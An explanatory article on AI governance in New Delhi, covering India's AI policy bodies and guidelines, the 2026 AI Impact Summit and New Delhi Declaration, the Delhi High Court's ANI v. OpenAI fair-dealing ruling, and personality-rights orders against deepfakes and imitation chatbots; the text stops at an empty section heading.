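# AI governance in New Delhi: policy bodies, the 2026 AI Impact Summit, the Delhi High Court and police facial recognition

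## New Delhi's AI policy bodies and the 2026 AI Impact Summit

New Delhi is the capital of India, and the ministries of the national government, which Indians call the Union government, set policy on artificial intelligence (AI) there. In February 2026 the city hosted the fourth in a series of global AI summits. The Delhi High Court hears many of India's leading cases on AI training data and on deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, video or audio that falsely depict a real person. The Delhi Police run a large facial recognition network.

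New Delhi is in Delhi, a Union territory with its own elected assembly and chief minister. The constitution excludes police, public order and land from the assembly's powers, so the Delhi Police answer to the Union Ministry of Home Affairs, not to Delhi's elected government.

An AI lawsuit in the Delhi High Court usually starts before a single judge. A Division Bench of two judges hears appeals from that judge, and the Supreme Court, also in New Delhi, can then take the case. Because suits last for years, claimants tend to ask early for an interim injunction, a temporary order that restrains the other side until the court decides the case. The judge rules on that request prima facie, on a first view of the evidence, and may decide differently after a trial. A public interest litigation (PIL) is a petition that someone files on behalf of the public, not only over their own injury.

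### Who makes AI policy

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads the Union government's work on AI. It writes the rules for online platforms, including the 2026 rules on synthetic content, and runs the government's AI funding programmes. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, advises but cannot issue rules or impose fines. It wrote a national AI strategy in 2018, and an official explainer, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), still credits it with strategic vision and coordination across sectors.

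Government funding for AI goes through the IndiaAI Mission, which covers computing power, datasets, models, skills and AI safety work. The Union cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024 with about ₹10,372 crore (then roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. Much of the effort goes into graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. By February 2026 the Mission had more than 38,000 GPUs in a subsidised pool, against a target of 100,000, according to the Press Information Bureau. It also backs Indian foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems that others use to build applications. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) lists four supported startups. The Mission covers up to a quarter of each startup's computing costs, with 40% of that support given as grants and 60% as equity. If the government holds the equity,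 it will part-own some of the developers that it may later have to regulate.

The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the IT minister announced in January 2025, is also part of the Mission. It works as a hub, with universities and other partners as the spokes. Ravindran and colleagues want it to test AI systems, draft standards, advise ministries and represent India in the international network of such institutes. They leave enforcement with the regulators of each sector, such as the Reserve Bank of India for finance.

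### The Governance Guidelines and what binds anyone

*India AI Governance Guidelines* is the main statement of the Union government's approach. MeitY appointed the drafting committee in July 2025 and, according to SCC Online's *MeitY launches India’s AI Governance Guidance with ‘Do No Harm’ principle* (2025), announced the guidelines on 5 November. That headline is misleading, since "do no harm" is not among the committee's seven principles, or sutras. They are trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandability by design, and safety together with resilience and sustainability. Innovation over restraint matters most for policy. Other things being equal, the committee wrote, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint".

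The committee therefore asks companies to obey existing law, adopt voluntary codes, publish transparency reports and give people a way to complain. It says regulators should avoid licences and prior approvals unless they deem them necessary. The government should build a national database of AI incidents, to which companies can report without fear of penalties, and should grade liability by a company's function, the level of risk and the care it took. Ravindran and colleagues also list loss of control over AI systems among the main risks. They recommend human review at critical decision points and automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for people to intervene, as in high-speed trading.

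The committee's recommendations are proposals to the government, so a company that ignores them breaks no law, even though a few use words like "mandate" (for complaint channels) and "require" (for human oversight of critical infrastructure). Companies are still bound by existing law: the Information Technology Act, 2000, the criminal code, consumer law and the rules of sector regulators. The committee relied on these laws to conclude that India needed no separate AI law "at this stage".

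The committee's own text shows weak spots in that argument. The committee cited the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 as the law governing the use of personal data to train models, yet noted in the same chapter that the Act was not yet in force. It also conceded that platforms' legal immunity for users' content probably does not cover many systems that generate content themselves. It proposed amendments to address such gaps and left new statutes to the long term.

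In April 2026 MeitY created the AI Governance and Economic Group, which IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* describes as the first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries. The drafting committee had wanted the Principal Scientific Adviser, the government's senior science official, to chair the group. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs it instead, according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*. MeitY's top civil servant chairs the expert committee that advises the group, so the ministry that promotes AI also leads both bodies that weigh its risks. By the end of the month, unnamed officials had told reporters that the group would push for a single legal framework for AI companies, including the developers of language models. Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, quotes one of them as saying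 that such companies "must be held accountable".

Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that on 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month and called safety its most important point. In the same remarks, he said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take the primary responsibility. Two weeks later, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026), he took a firmer position, saying the risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law. The paper, which would set out the law's contents, missed its deadline and has yet to appear. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), published on 6 December.

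Outside government, the city's influence on these texts has come mostly from individuals and small projects. The Indian Institute of Technology Delhi (IIT Delhi) opened a school of AI in 2020, now the Yardi School of AI, and is a partner in an IndiaAI Mission project on privacy-preserving machine learning. But nobody from IIT Delhi sat on the eleven-member drafting committee, whose chairman, Balaraman Ravindran, teaches at IIT Madras in Chennai. New Delhi's think tanks had a closer link through committee member Amlan Mohanty, who had co-written a 2024 study of AI regulation in India for one of them, Carnegie India. Others took part through the public consultation on an earlier draft, which drew more than 2,500 submissions. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in the city, is better known here for its records requests about police facial recognition.

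### From the G20 to the AI Impact Summit

Some of the language in the 2026 New Delhi Declaration dates from two meetings that India chaired in New Delhi in 2023. At the G20 summit in September, leaders endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach to AI that would maximise its benefits and take account of its risks. India's theme for the year was the Sanskrit phrase "Vasudhaiva Kutumbakam" (the world is one family). In December, ministers of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental group, called for equitable access to computing power and datasets. The 2026 declaration repeats the Sanskrit phrase and the concern with access, but not the G20's mention of risks.

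The summit series began as the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. India attended, and Computer Weekly lists it among the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration. Meetings in Seoul and Paris followed. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025 with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and offered to host the next one.

The word "safety" had disappeared from the summit's title before India hosted it. The second meeting was called the AI Seoul Summit, and the French called theirs the AI Action Summit. India's choice of "impact" matched what the organisers wanted to talk about. Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026) records that at Davos, a month before the summit, Vaishnaw described India's approach in terms of the large-scale spread of AI and its economic viability.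 On that view, the test of AI policy is how many people use the technology and whether it pays for itself.

The organisers divided the work among seven themes, which they called chakras, and gave each a working group. An exhibition at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in the city, followed the same themes and ran from 16 to 21 February. It covered more than 70,000 square metres across ten arenas and included thirteen country pavilions, and the government added a day for the public. The Press Information Bureau's *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026) gives these figures and reports Modi's pitch to developers that any AI model that succeeds in India can work anywhere.

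### What the New Delhi Declaration commits its endorsers to

The New Delhi Declaration is a voluntary political statement. Governments that endorse it take on no duty under international law, no parliament has to ratify it, and no court or agency can enforce it. It can still matter if its wording contains a promise definite enough for others to hold a government to.

The endorsers promise little in the official text, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published. They "recognize" and "take note" of things six times each. They say "we will" once, committing to "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty". Near the end they "remain committed" to their shared aspirations. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. Each theme comes with a document or platform.

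| Theme in the Declaration | Document or platform | What endorsers do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Take note of it |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons | Take note of it |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | Recognize its development |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Take note of it |
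| Access for Social Empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices | Take note of its development |
| Human Capital | Principles for reskilling; a playbook on workforce development | Take note of them |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Guiding principles; a playbook on AI infrastructure | Recognize that the principles "would guide us"; take note of the playbook |

In two paragraphs on secure and trusted AI, the Declaration's endorsers recognize the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They add that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. The Trusted AI Commons is meant to collect tools, benchmarks and good practice for anyone to use. The Declaration creates no duty to test a model, report an incident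 or share information about a dangerous model. It does not use the words "safe", "safety" or "risk", although the matching theme at the exhibition was "Safe and Trusted AI" and the Union government's own Guidelines, published three months earlier, discuss loss of control at some length.

Governments had settled the wording of the summit declaration before discussions in New Delhi began, so delegates had little chance to change it there. A draft dated 10 February, which circulated among European governments as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost word for word the final text.

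The New Delhi text's weak wording may have helped persuade governments to endorse it. The 2025 Paris statement referred to "Trust and Safety" and commended the work at Bletchley and Seoul, as the text in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* shows. It drew some 60 signatories at the time, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* noted the absence of the United States and Britain. Both endorsed the New Delhi text, as did China and Russia. Weak wording is a less obvious explanation for Britain's endorsement, because Britain had complained in 2025 that the Paris statement was too vague on global governance and national security, and the New Delhi text is vaguer still on both. It fits the United States better. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, rejected centralised oversight of AI in a speech at the summit and urged other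 countries to build on American technology.

### Counting endorsers and dollars

Reports give different numbers of endorsers because the list stayed open. On 21 February it had 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to the 91 reported in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), from 24 February. The Ministry of External Affairs now lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency.

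Vaishnaw gave two investment totals, which measure different things. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology over two years. *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (NewsX, 2026) reports that he put commitments to infrastructure at more than $250 billion. Two Indian conglomerates account for much of what companies announced, with Reliance pledging $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. Not all of that spending can fall within two years, so the two totals should not be added together, and neither measures money already spent.

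### Company commitments, critics and the organisers' case

Participating Indian companies and global developers of the most advanced models made their own promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also agreed to strengthen the testing of their models in underrepresented languages and cultures, which addresses a weakness of models trained mostly on English. The commitments are voluntary, but they are more specific than anything in the Declaration. Neither deals with misuse of a model or loss of control over one.

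Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. The Declaration's text supports his account. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued for binding rules, was less critical, saying that any commitments were a good sign if they led to binding agreements later. Nolan criticised the Declaration for not acknowledging that a few countries and companies hold the computing power, data and expertise needed for the most advanced models, with the United States and China controlling roughly 90% of AI computing infrastructure. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, saw strong interest in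 open-source and locally adapted AI beyond the photo opportunities with Silicon Valley executives.

The organisers answer that most countries face a different problem from the one that occupies safety researchers. These countries do not build frontier models, and their hospitals, schools and farms will get little from AI unless somebody makes computing power and usable applications affordable. In a foreword to the Guidelines, S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, called the concentration of computing power, data and models in a few hands the "critical challenge". As a remedy, the drafting committee proposed building AI services on public digital systems of the kind India already runs for identity, payments and data exchange. The case is serious, and the number of endorsers from Africa, Asia and Latin America suggests that it has support there.

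The Declaration does little for governments that want access to AI more than they want safety rules. It gives them no computing time, money or technology transfer. Brakel complained that the summit left out safety. By the organisers' own measure, it also left out most of the access, or at least postponed it to the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and the Global AI Impact Commons.

The Charter is a framework for promoting access to basic AI resources, and the Commons is a platform through which countries can copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere. The Declaration sets no deadline, budget, secretariat or reporting duty for either. Four more endorsers have joined since the summit closed, but their endorsements don't show that any government has obtained computing time through the Charter or copied a project through the Commons.

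## ANI v. OpenAI: whether training AI on news is fair dealing

India has no AI statute, so judges have to apply older laws to AI companies. Asian News International (ANI), a New Delhi news agency, sued ChatGPT's American maker, OpenAI, for copying its articles without a licence. In July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused ANI an interim injunction and held, prima facie, that storing its articles to train ChatGPT was fair dealing under the Copyright Act, 1957. The ruling, *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026), is India's first substantive decision on training AI with copyrighted text.

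Fair dealing is a use of a copyrighted work that section 52 of the Act permits without a licence. It is narrower than American "fair use", which can excuse copying for any purpose if the use is fair on the whole. Section 52(1)(a) covers only three purposes: private or personal use, including research; criticism or review; and the reporting of current events. OpenAI relied on the first of these.

### Two claims and six intervenors

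ANI claims that OpenAI copied and stored its articles to train the large language models behind ChatGPT (the training claim) and that ChatGPT's answers reproduce those articles (the output claim). A company can win on one claim and lose on the other, because whether a model was trained lawfully does not determine whether its answers reproduce articles.

Bansal let six outside groups make legal arguments. The Federation of Indian Publishers, the Digital News Publishers Association and the Indian Music Industry, which represents record producers, supported ANI. The startup Flux Labs AI and the think tanks IGAP Project and Broadband India Forum supported OpenAI. The court also appointed two independent advisers, the advocate Adarsh Ramanujan and the academic Arul George Scaria, who disagreed on most of the central questions. Bansal sided with Ramanujan on jurisdiction and storage, and with Scaria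 on fair dealing.

### Servers in the United States

OpenAI stores its training data and trains its models in the United States, and argued that the Indian Act could not apply there. Bansal first considered his jurisdiction. He could hear the suit because section 62(2) lets copyright owners sue where they carry on business, and ANI's head office is in New Delhi.

Whether the Act covered the training was a harder question. Bansal agreed that the Act has no force outside India, but he treated storage on American servers as the last step in a process that began when OpenAI accessed ANI's articles from India and sent them abroad. He reasoned that if only the last step counted, infringers could escape Indian law by moving their servers out of India. He also declined to separate the training from the outputs, which depend on it and reach users in Delhi.

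That last reason is the weaker one, because Bansal went on to find that the outputs in evidence had not come from training on the articles at issue. Scaria, who supported OpenAI on this point, thought access from India was not enough to bring foreign storage under the Act. He noted that Getty Images had not pressed its training claim against Stability AI in Britain, because the training took place elsewhere.

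### Why the output claim failed

ANI argued that OpenAI's models had memorised its articles, meaning they had retained the text closely enough to repeat passages. Its complaint gave nine examples of ChatGPT's answers. But the articles in question dated from August and September 2024, after the training cut-offs the court recorded for GPT-4 (April 2022) and GPT-4o (April 2024), so the models could not have memorised them.

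Bansal inferred that ChatGPT had probably looked the articles up when ANI asked about them. In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches an outside source, such as a website, for material relevant to the user's question, and the model uses that material to write an answer.

An answer that copies a retrieved article is still a copy, so Bansal also compared the texts. Copyright protects how a journalist expresses the news, but not the facts. Under the Supreme Court's test in *R.G. Anand v. Deluxe Films* (1978), a judge asks whether someone who has seen both works would have the unmistakable impression that one copies the other. At the hearings, ANI's counsel focused on an interview with the mother of Neeraj Chopra, an Olympic javelin thrower. ChatGPT first paraphrased the interview. When ANI asked it to try to give the mother's exact words, it gave part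 of a quotation with its own commentary.

Bansal found no substantial copying. He added that the quoted words, and the right to translate them from Hindi, belonged to Chopra's mother unless she had assigned them to ANI. He also called the second request an adversarial prompt, which he defined as an input carefully designed to manipulate a model. That label doesn't seem to fit, since any reader who wanted the quotation might ask for it the same way. His finding doesn't depend on the label, because the shared passage was short and prima facie not ANI's property.

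The judgment is less consistent on retrieval. Bansal noted that ANI had not pleaded that RAG outputs infringed its copyright, and Ramanujan had asked him to leave the issue for trial. Yet Bansal concluded that ChatGPT's RAG outputs do not infringe. The safest reading is that this conclusion covers only the answers in evidence, most of which ANI's counsel did not argue individually.

### Storage is reproduction

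ANI won the first point on the training claim. Section 14(a)(i) gives the owner of a literary work the exclusive right to reproduce it, and since 1994 this has included storing it "in any medium by electronic means". Scaria and Flux Labs argued that storage matters only as part of a reproduction and is not a separate right. Bansal disagreed. The section makes no exception for temporary copies, and the copier's purpose is irrelevant at this stage. OpenAI's arguments that its models draw only on grammar, syntax and linguistic patterns, and that a finished model has no access to the stored text, therefore did not help it here.

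ANI had not identified any article in the training data, and Bansal said its complaint lacked the facts to support a finding of infringement through training. He continued his analysis only because OpenAI admitted storing ANI's works at least temporarily. Such storage infringes copyright unless section 52 permits it. Under section 52(1)(a), the storage must serve a listed purpose (the purpose test) and the dealing must be fair (the fairness test).

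### The purpose test: "private" and "research"

ANI's simplest objection was that OpenAI copies for profit. Bansal persuasively answered that several other parts of section 52 are expressly limited to non-commercial use, but section 52(1)(a) is not. It also protects reviewers and reporters, who are usually paid.

Ramanujan argued that "private or personal use" describes what individuals do. He said OpenAI may train its models in private, but the use is not private because the purpose is to make a product for the public. Bansal replied that if "private" meant the same as "personal", one of the words would be redundant. He added that dictionaries also apply "private" to companies and closed groups, and that OpenAI kept the stored articles in a closed space that only its models could access.

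The redundancy argument shows that "private" must add something to "personal", but not that the addition covers building a commercial product. Bansal's test depends on who can see the copies, while the statute refers to the purpose of the dealing. If secrecy is enough, a firm that buys one copy of a trade journal and scans it for a thousand employees also makes private use of it, and only the fairness test could stop the firm.

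The main Indian case Bansal cited, a Supreme Court decision about a dance institute, does not settle the matter. He said the court held that a performance there was private use, but in the passage he quotes, it said only that an injunction would not apply *if* a performance fell within the clause. Ramanujan had also warned that the court made its remarks about institutions without argument on the point.

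On "research", ANI said that OpenAI merely copies creative work and generates responses from it. Bansal answered that research is usually a closed, intermediate stage before something public, as when a chemist studies compounds before developing a drug. He regarded training as a form of research because it analyses stored text to build a system that can produce new text. In its appeal, ANI argues that the clause does not permit commercial exploitation at scale, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

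He then extended the word to machines through "updating construction", the principle that courts read an old statute in light of later technology. The Supreme Court had used it to admit expert evidence on typewriting under an 1872 Act that did not mention typewriters. Bansal thought it would be equally wrong to deny an AI teacher the Copyright Act's exception for classroom copying.

Updating construction answers the objection that only humans can do research, but not ANI's objection, which would apply equally if OpenAI employed thousands of people to read the articles and write a commercial product from what they learned. *CCH Canadian* supports Bansal on that point, because Canada's Supreme Court held that lawyers who look up cases for paying clients are doing research. But if every closed process that precedes a product counts as research, the term would cover almost all product development.

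### The fairness test and harm to the market

The Act does not define fairness, and Bansal found no single test in the Indian cases. He chose three factors for this dispute: whether OpenAI used the articles only for training, whether that use would compete with ANI or damage its legitimate interests, and whether ChatGPT served the public interest. OpenAI satisfied the first because ANI had shown no other use of them. It satisfied the third because ChatGPT helps with education, translation, research and access for people with disabilities, though almost any popular AI product could pass that part of the test.

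Most of the dispute about fairness concerns market harm. ANI sells a news feed to other media and earns advertising revenue from its website and social media channels. It said that ChatGPT's summaries and quotations drew readers away. Bansal found that ChatGPT served a different purpose, that its news answers were snippets with a reference to the source, and that ANI had produced no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue. The lack of evidence was a reasonable ground for refusing an injunction, since ANI had the burden of making its case at this stage, but it is weak support for his prima facie conclusion that the use would cause no potential damage. Traffic records produced at trial could change that conclusion.

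ANI has a better argument from the licensing market. It says OpenAI pays other publishers, including the Financial Times and the Associated Press, for their content. Srivastava reports in *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT* that ANI asks in its appeal what those licences are for if training is fair dealing. Bansal did not answer this directly. He said elsewhere that developers could not afford to build a language model if they needed licences from many sources, but that does not address the loss to publishers.

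OpenAI could reply that the licences, by ANI's own account, cover distribution as well as training, so they don't prove that anyone pays for training alone. It could also argue that a lost fee harms ANI only if the law entitles ANI to charge one, which is what the court had to decide.

The Digital News Publishers Association raised the broader worry that models trained on news will weaken the market for news, citing *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US case about training on books. Bansal instead quoted *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which another US judge compared the complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well will produce competing works. He used both cases to support his view that ChatGPT serves a different purpose from news articles. Both cases apply the American four-factor fair use test, which he had just said does not govern in India.

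### Why the licence offer counted against ANI

To obtain an interim injunction, ANI also had to show that refusing one would do more harm than granting it, and that money could not make up for its loss. On 3 October 2024, weeks before it sued, ANI had offered OpenAI a licence to its content for $7.5 million. Bansal took the letter as proof that ANI's loss could be measured in money. Damages would therefore compensate ANI if it won at trial, whereas OpenAI might never recover its losses from an injunction.

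He also noted that ANI could have blocked OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, but had not. OpenAI said it had since blocked ANI's website for both training and search. ANI replied that its articles also appear on its subscribers' sites. Bansal answered that the subscribers could block crawlers too.

The offer was relevant only to the remedy. ANI did not consent to copying by naming a price that OpenAI never paid. Still, the reasoning disadvantages publishers that try to negotiate before suing, since their offers give the other side an argument against an injunction. The letter could also have helped ANI show market harm, as evidence of a lost sale, but Bansal did not consider it on that question.

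ANI also argues in its appeal that the balance of harm favours it. OpenAI had pleaded that ANI's articles were a minuscule part of its training data, so it is hard to see how losing them would damage AI development. But Bansal feared the effect beyond OpenAI, on language models under development in India and on millions of ChatGPT users.

### How far the ruling reaches

An explanation attached to section 52(1)(a) protects the electronic storage of any work for the listed purposes, including the incidental storage of a computer program "which is not itself an infringing copy". ANI read that condition as applying to every stored work. Bansal, relying partly on the explanation's commas, applied it only to computer programs. On his reading, a developer that took its training text from a pirate library would not lose the defence for that reason alone.

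Whether using such a source would be fair remains open. ANI had not accused OpenAI of using pirate sites or breaking through a paywall. Bansal noted that the *Bartz* court had approved the scanning of lawfully bought books but not the use of pirate libraries. None of his three fairness factors concerns where a copy came from, though he wrote them for the facts of this case.

A developer that gave third parties access to its corpus would probably lose under this judgment. Bansal called OpenAI's use private because nobody outside could read or download the stored text. He distinguished two earlier rulings, against a publisher of exam papers and a music streaming service, because those defendants had supplied the copied works to others. The same reasoning could cause difficulty for others who publish training datasets. Bansal mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a usual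 source of training text, but he did not consider whether compiling or sharing such an archive would be fair dealing.

The judgment also does not decide what happens if ChatGPT prints an article word for word after an ordinary prompt, though the reasoning favours the publisher. Bansal accepted that reproducing a protected work and communicating it to the public without a licence infringes copyright. ANI had relied on *GEMA v. OpenAI*, in which a Munich court held OpenAI liable in November 2025 for song lyrics that its models had memorised. Bansal distinguished that decision, without rejecting it, because the German claimant had excluded online search and used ordinary prompts, and the models had reproduced the lyrics verbatim. An Indian publisher with similar evidence would still have to show that the passage was protected expression, which Bansal made harder for news than for songs. But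 such evidence would also weaken his finding that OpenAI used the articles only for training.

### The government's licensing proposal

The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), the Union department responsible for copyright, had proposed a different answer in a December 2025 working paper. The proposal would give AI developers a mandatory licence to train on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access. Copyright owners could not refuse, but would have a right to royalties, which a central body would collect from developers and distribute.

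Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, presents the ruling as a departure from the DPIIT paper. The two do differ on payment, since a developer pays nothing under fair dealing. But Bansal's economic objection was to making developers obtain licences from many sources, and the DPIIT scheme would replace those with a single licence. Bansal's reasoning doesn't show that developers couldn't afford a single statutory royalty.

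The DPIIT scheme would pay publishers but take away some of their control. Bansal counted it against ANI that it had not blocked OpenAI's crawlers, which assumes that a publisher can keep its work out of training. Under the scheme, publishers would have no legal right to withhold work that developers could lawfully access. The scheme is stricter than Bansal's reading of section 52 on pirated sources, because its licence would require lawful access.

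The scheme was still a proposal when Bansal ruled, and he noted that section 52 was last amended in 2012. Parliament would have to amend the Act to introduce the scheme. If the ruling stands, the amendment would also need to remove training from fair dealing, since developers would otherwise have no reason to pay for what they may do for free.

### The appeal

ANI appealed to a Division Bench, which was due to hear the case on 14 September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Delhi HC to hear ANI's copyright appeal against OpenAI on September 14* (2026). On 15 September, Justices Avneesh Jhingan and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora asked OpenAI to respond and set the next hearing for 5 December. Bansal's refusal of an injunction stands unless the bench overturns it. Even if it does, the case would still have to go to trial, and Bansal wrote that his observations would not affect the outcome.

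OpenAI is also contesting the ruling's finding that Indian law covers its training abroad, in a filing made on 21 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). OpenAI argues that merely accessing content does not breach copyright, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Asks Delhi High Court to Rule Indian Copyright Law Can't Cover* (2026).

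If the bench agrees, it could decide the training claim without ruling on whether training is fair dealing. Foreign developers that train abroad would then face little legal risk under the Indian Act for that training. Companies that train their models in India, which the Union government is subsidising, would still need to know whether fair dealing covers it.

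## Deepfakes, personality rights and AI-generated text before the Delhi High Court

Copyright protects works such as articles and films, so it offers little help to someone whose face and voice appear in a deepfake that copies no particular work. People in that position usually rely on personality rights, which give them legal control over the use of their name, face, voice and other identifying traits. Verma writes in *Borrowed Clothes* (2026) that in almost any week of 2026 a film star, cricketer or television personality went to the Delhi High Court with such a complaint.

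### Where the court finds personality rights

No Indian statute names personality rights, so judges draw them from other law. The broadest source is Article 21 of the constitution. The legal information service Nyaaya (2025) explains that judges read its guarantee of life and liberty to include dignity, autonomy and privacy, and therefore control over one's persona. Passing off, a claim against traders who falsely suggest a link with someone else, requires the claimant to have a reputation that customers would recognise. Copyright covers photographs and films, but it usually belongs to their maker, not the person shown. Performers' rights give actors and singers control over recordings of their performances, but a cloned voice speaking new words may not copy any recording.

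Kolay (2024), in *Lights, Camera and Action*, argues that Indian courts ground personality rights in privacy or property, depending on the context. That choice can affect whether heirs can enforce the rights. In 2023 Justice C. Hari Shankar held that the actor Sushant Singh Rajput's personality rights had died with him, so Rajput's father could not use them against a film about his son's life. If the judge had treated them as ordinary property, the father could have argued that he inherited them.

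Defamation is a separate claim over false statements that damage a reputation. A personality-rights claim does not require such damage, so an unlicensed advertisement with a flattering photograph can be enough. Data protection law regulates how organisations process information about identifiable people, famous or not. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 excludes data that people have made public themselves, including many of the photographs and clips used in celebrity deepfakes.

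### The Anil Kapoor order

The court issued its best-known early order on AI and personality rights on 20 September 2023, in *Anil Kapoor v. Simply Life India*. Kapoor, a Bollywood actor, had complained about unlicensed merchandise, ringtones and morphed images. Justice Prathiba M. Singh restrained the defendants from using his name, image, voice or persona for commercial gain, including through AI and deepfakes. She extended the order to "jhakaas", a slang word for "excellent" that audiences associate with him.

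Singh accepted that free speech protects news, satire, parody and genuine criticism, but said it does not protect speech that tarnishes a person's personality. That limit is hard to apply, because a lot of satire is meant to tarnish its subject.

### One order step by step: Akira Nandan

In *Akira Desai alias Akira Nandan v. Sambhawaami Studios LLP & Ors* (2026), Nandan was a 21-year-old student whose father, Pawan Kalyan, is a film star and the deputy chief minister of Andhra Pradesh. Sambhawaami Studios had used AI to make *AI Love Story*, an hour-long science-fiction romance with Nandan's likeness in the lead role. The Telugu version had about 1.1 million views on YouTube. Nandan also complained about fabricated romantic scenes, fake profiles and an appeal for donations in his name.

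On 23 January Justice Tushar Rao Gedela granted an interim injunction *ex parte*, that is, before hearing the other side. Lawyers for Google and Meta attended, but nobody appeared for the studio. Gedela found a strong prima facie case and held that money could not repair the damage to Nandan's image.

Gedela relied on *DM Entertainment v. Baby Gift House*, a 2010 decision about dolls modelled on the singer Daler Mehndi. The judge in that case asked whether the public could identify the person and whether the defendant had taken enough of the persona to matter. He also warned that overemphasizing publicity rights could chill free speech, and gave caricature and parody as examples of expression the law should not restrict. Gedela quoted the warning in full but did not consider whether it might protect a work of fiction.

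His reasoning on fame is the most novel part of the order. Nandan had made a cameo appearance in one film, contributed to the music of another and run a YouTube channel with about 90,400 subscribers. Gedela presumed from this a "noticeable presence in the entertainment industry, though at infancy". He also treated the studio's decision to build a film around Nandan as evidence of a distinctive persona. That argument is circular, since it would give personality rights to anyone a deepfake maker chose to depict. It might be a good rule for victims, but Gedela did not defend it as one. Nandan is also a film star's son, so his case is weak evidence of how the court would treat someone unknown.

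The injunction also covers "John Does", people whom the plaintiff cannot yet identify. It bars them from using Nandan's name (including "Akira" alone), image, voice, gestures or mannerisms without his consent "for any commercial and/or personal gain and/or otherwise". Read literally, "otherwise" extends the ban to uses that bring no gain, such as a fan's drawing of him.

Gedela told Meta to notify the users behind a list of links, to remove the material itself if they did not do so within 72 hours, and to give Nandan their subscriber and login details within three weeks. Google also agreed to comply. According to the list, the studio's two versions of the film and its trailer were already private the day before the hearing. Most of the links still active led to other people's short clips, such as Nandan walking beside a cheetah or farming with his father. At first, the order therefore mainly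 affected people who had no part in making the film. Gedela asked the lawyers to help him devise a procedure for such cases, which suggests he had doubts about the one he used.

### Chatbots that imitate a person

In *Sonakshi Sinha v. Character Technologies*, decided on 20 March 2026, the Delhi High Court applied the same law to companies that run AI systems. Sinha, a film actor, sued chatbot platforms and online sellers. Verdictum's *Delhi High Court Restrains Use Of Sonakshi Sinha’s Persona* quotes Justice Jyoti Singh's finding that users talked to the chatbots as if they were talking to Sinha and generated obscene material. Singh restrained the defendants and unidentified others from exploiting Sinha's persona, and ordered the infringing links removed within 36 hours.

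The court had already restrained an unlicensed chatbot in 2024, in the actor Jackie Shroff's case. Singh's order matters because she treated the chatbot companies, prima facie, as exploiting Sinha's persona themselves. A video platform can argue that it only stores what users upload, but this is harder for a chatbot company to argue because its own model generates each answer, even if a user set up the character. Removing a chatbot also goes further than removing a video because it prevents future answers.

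### Narrower orders

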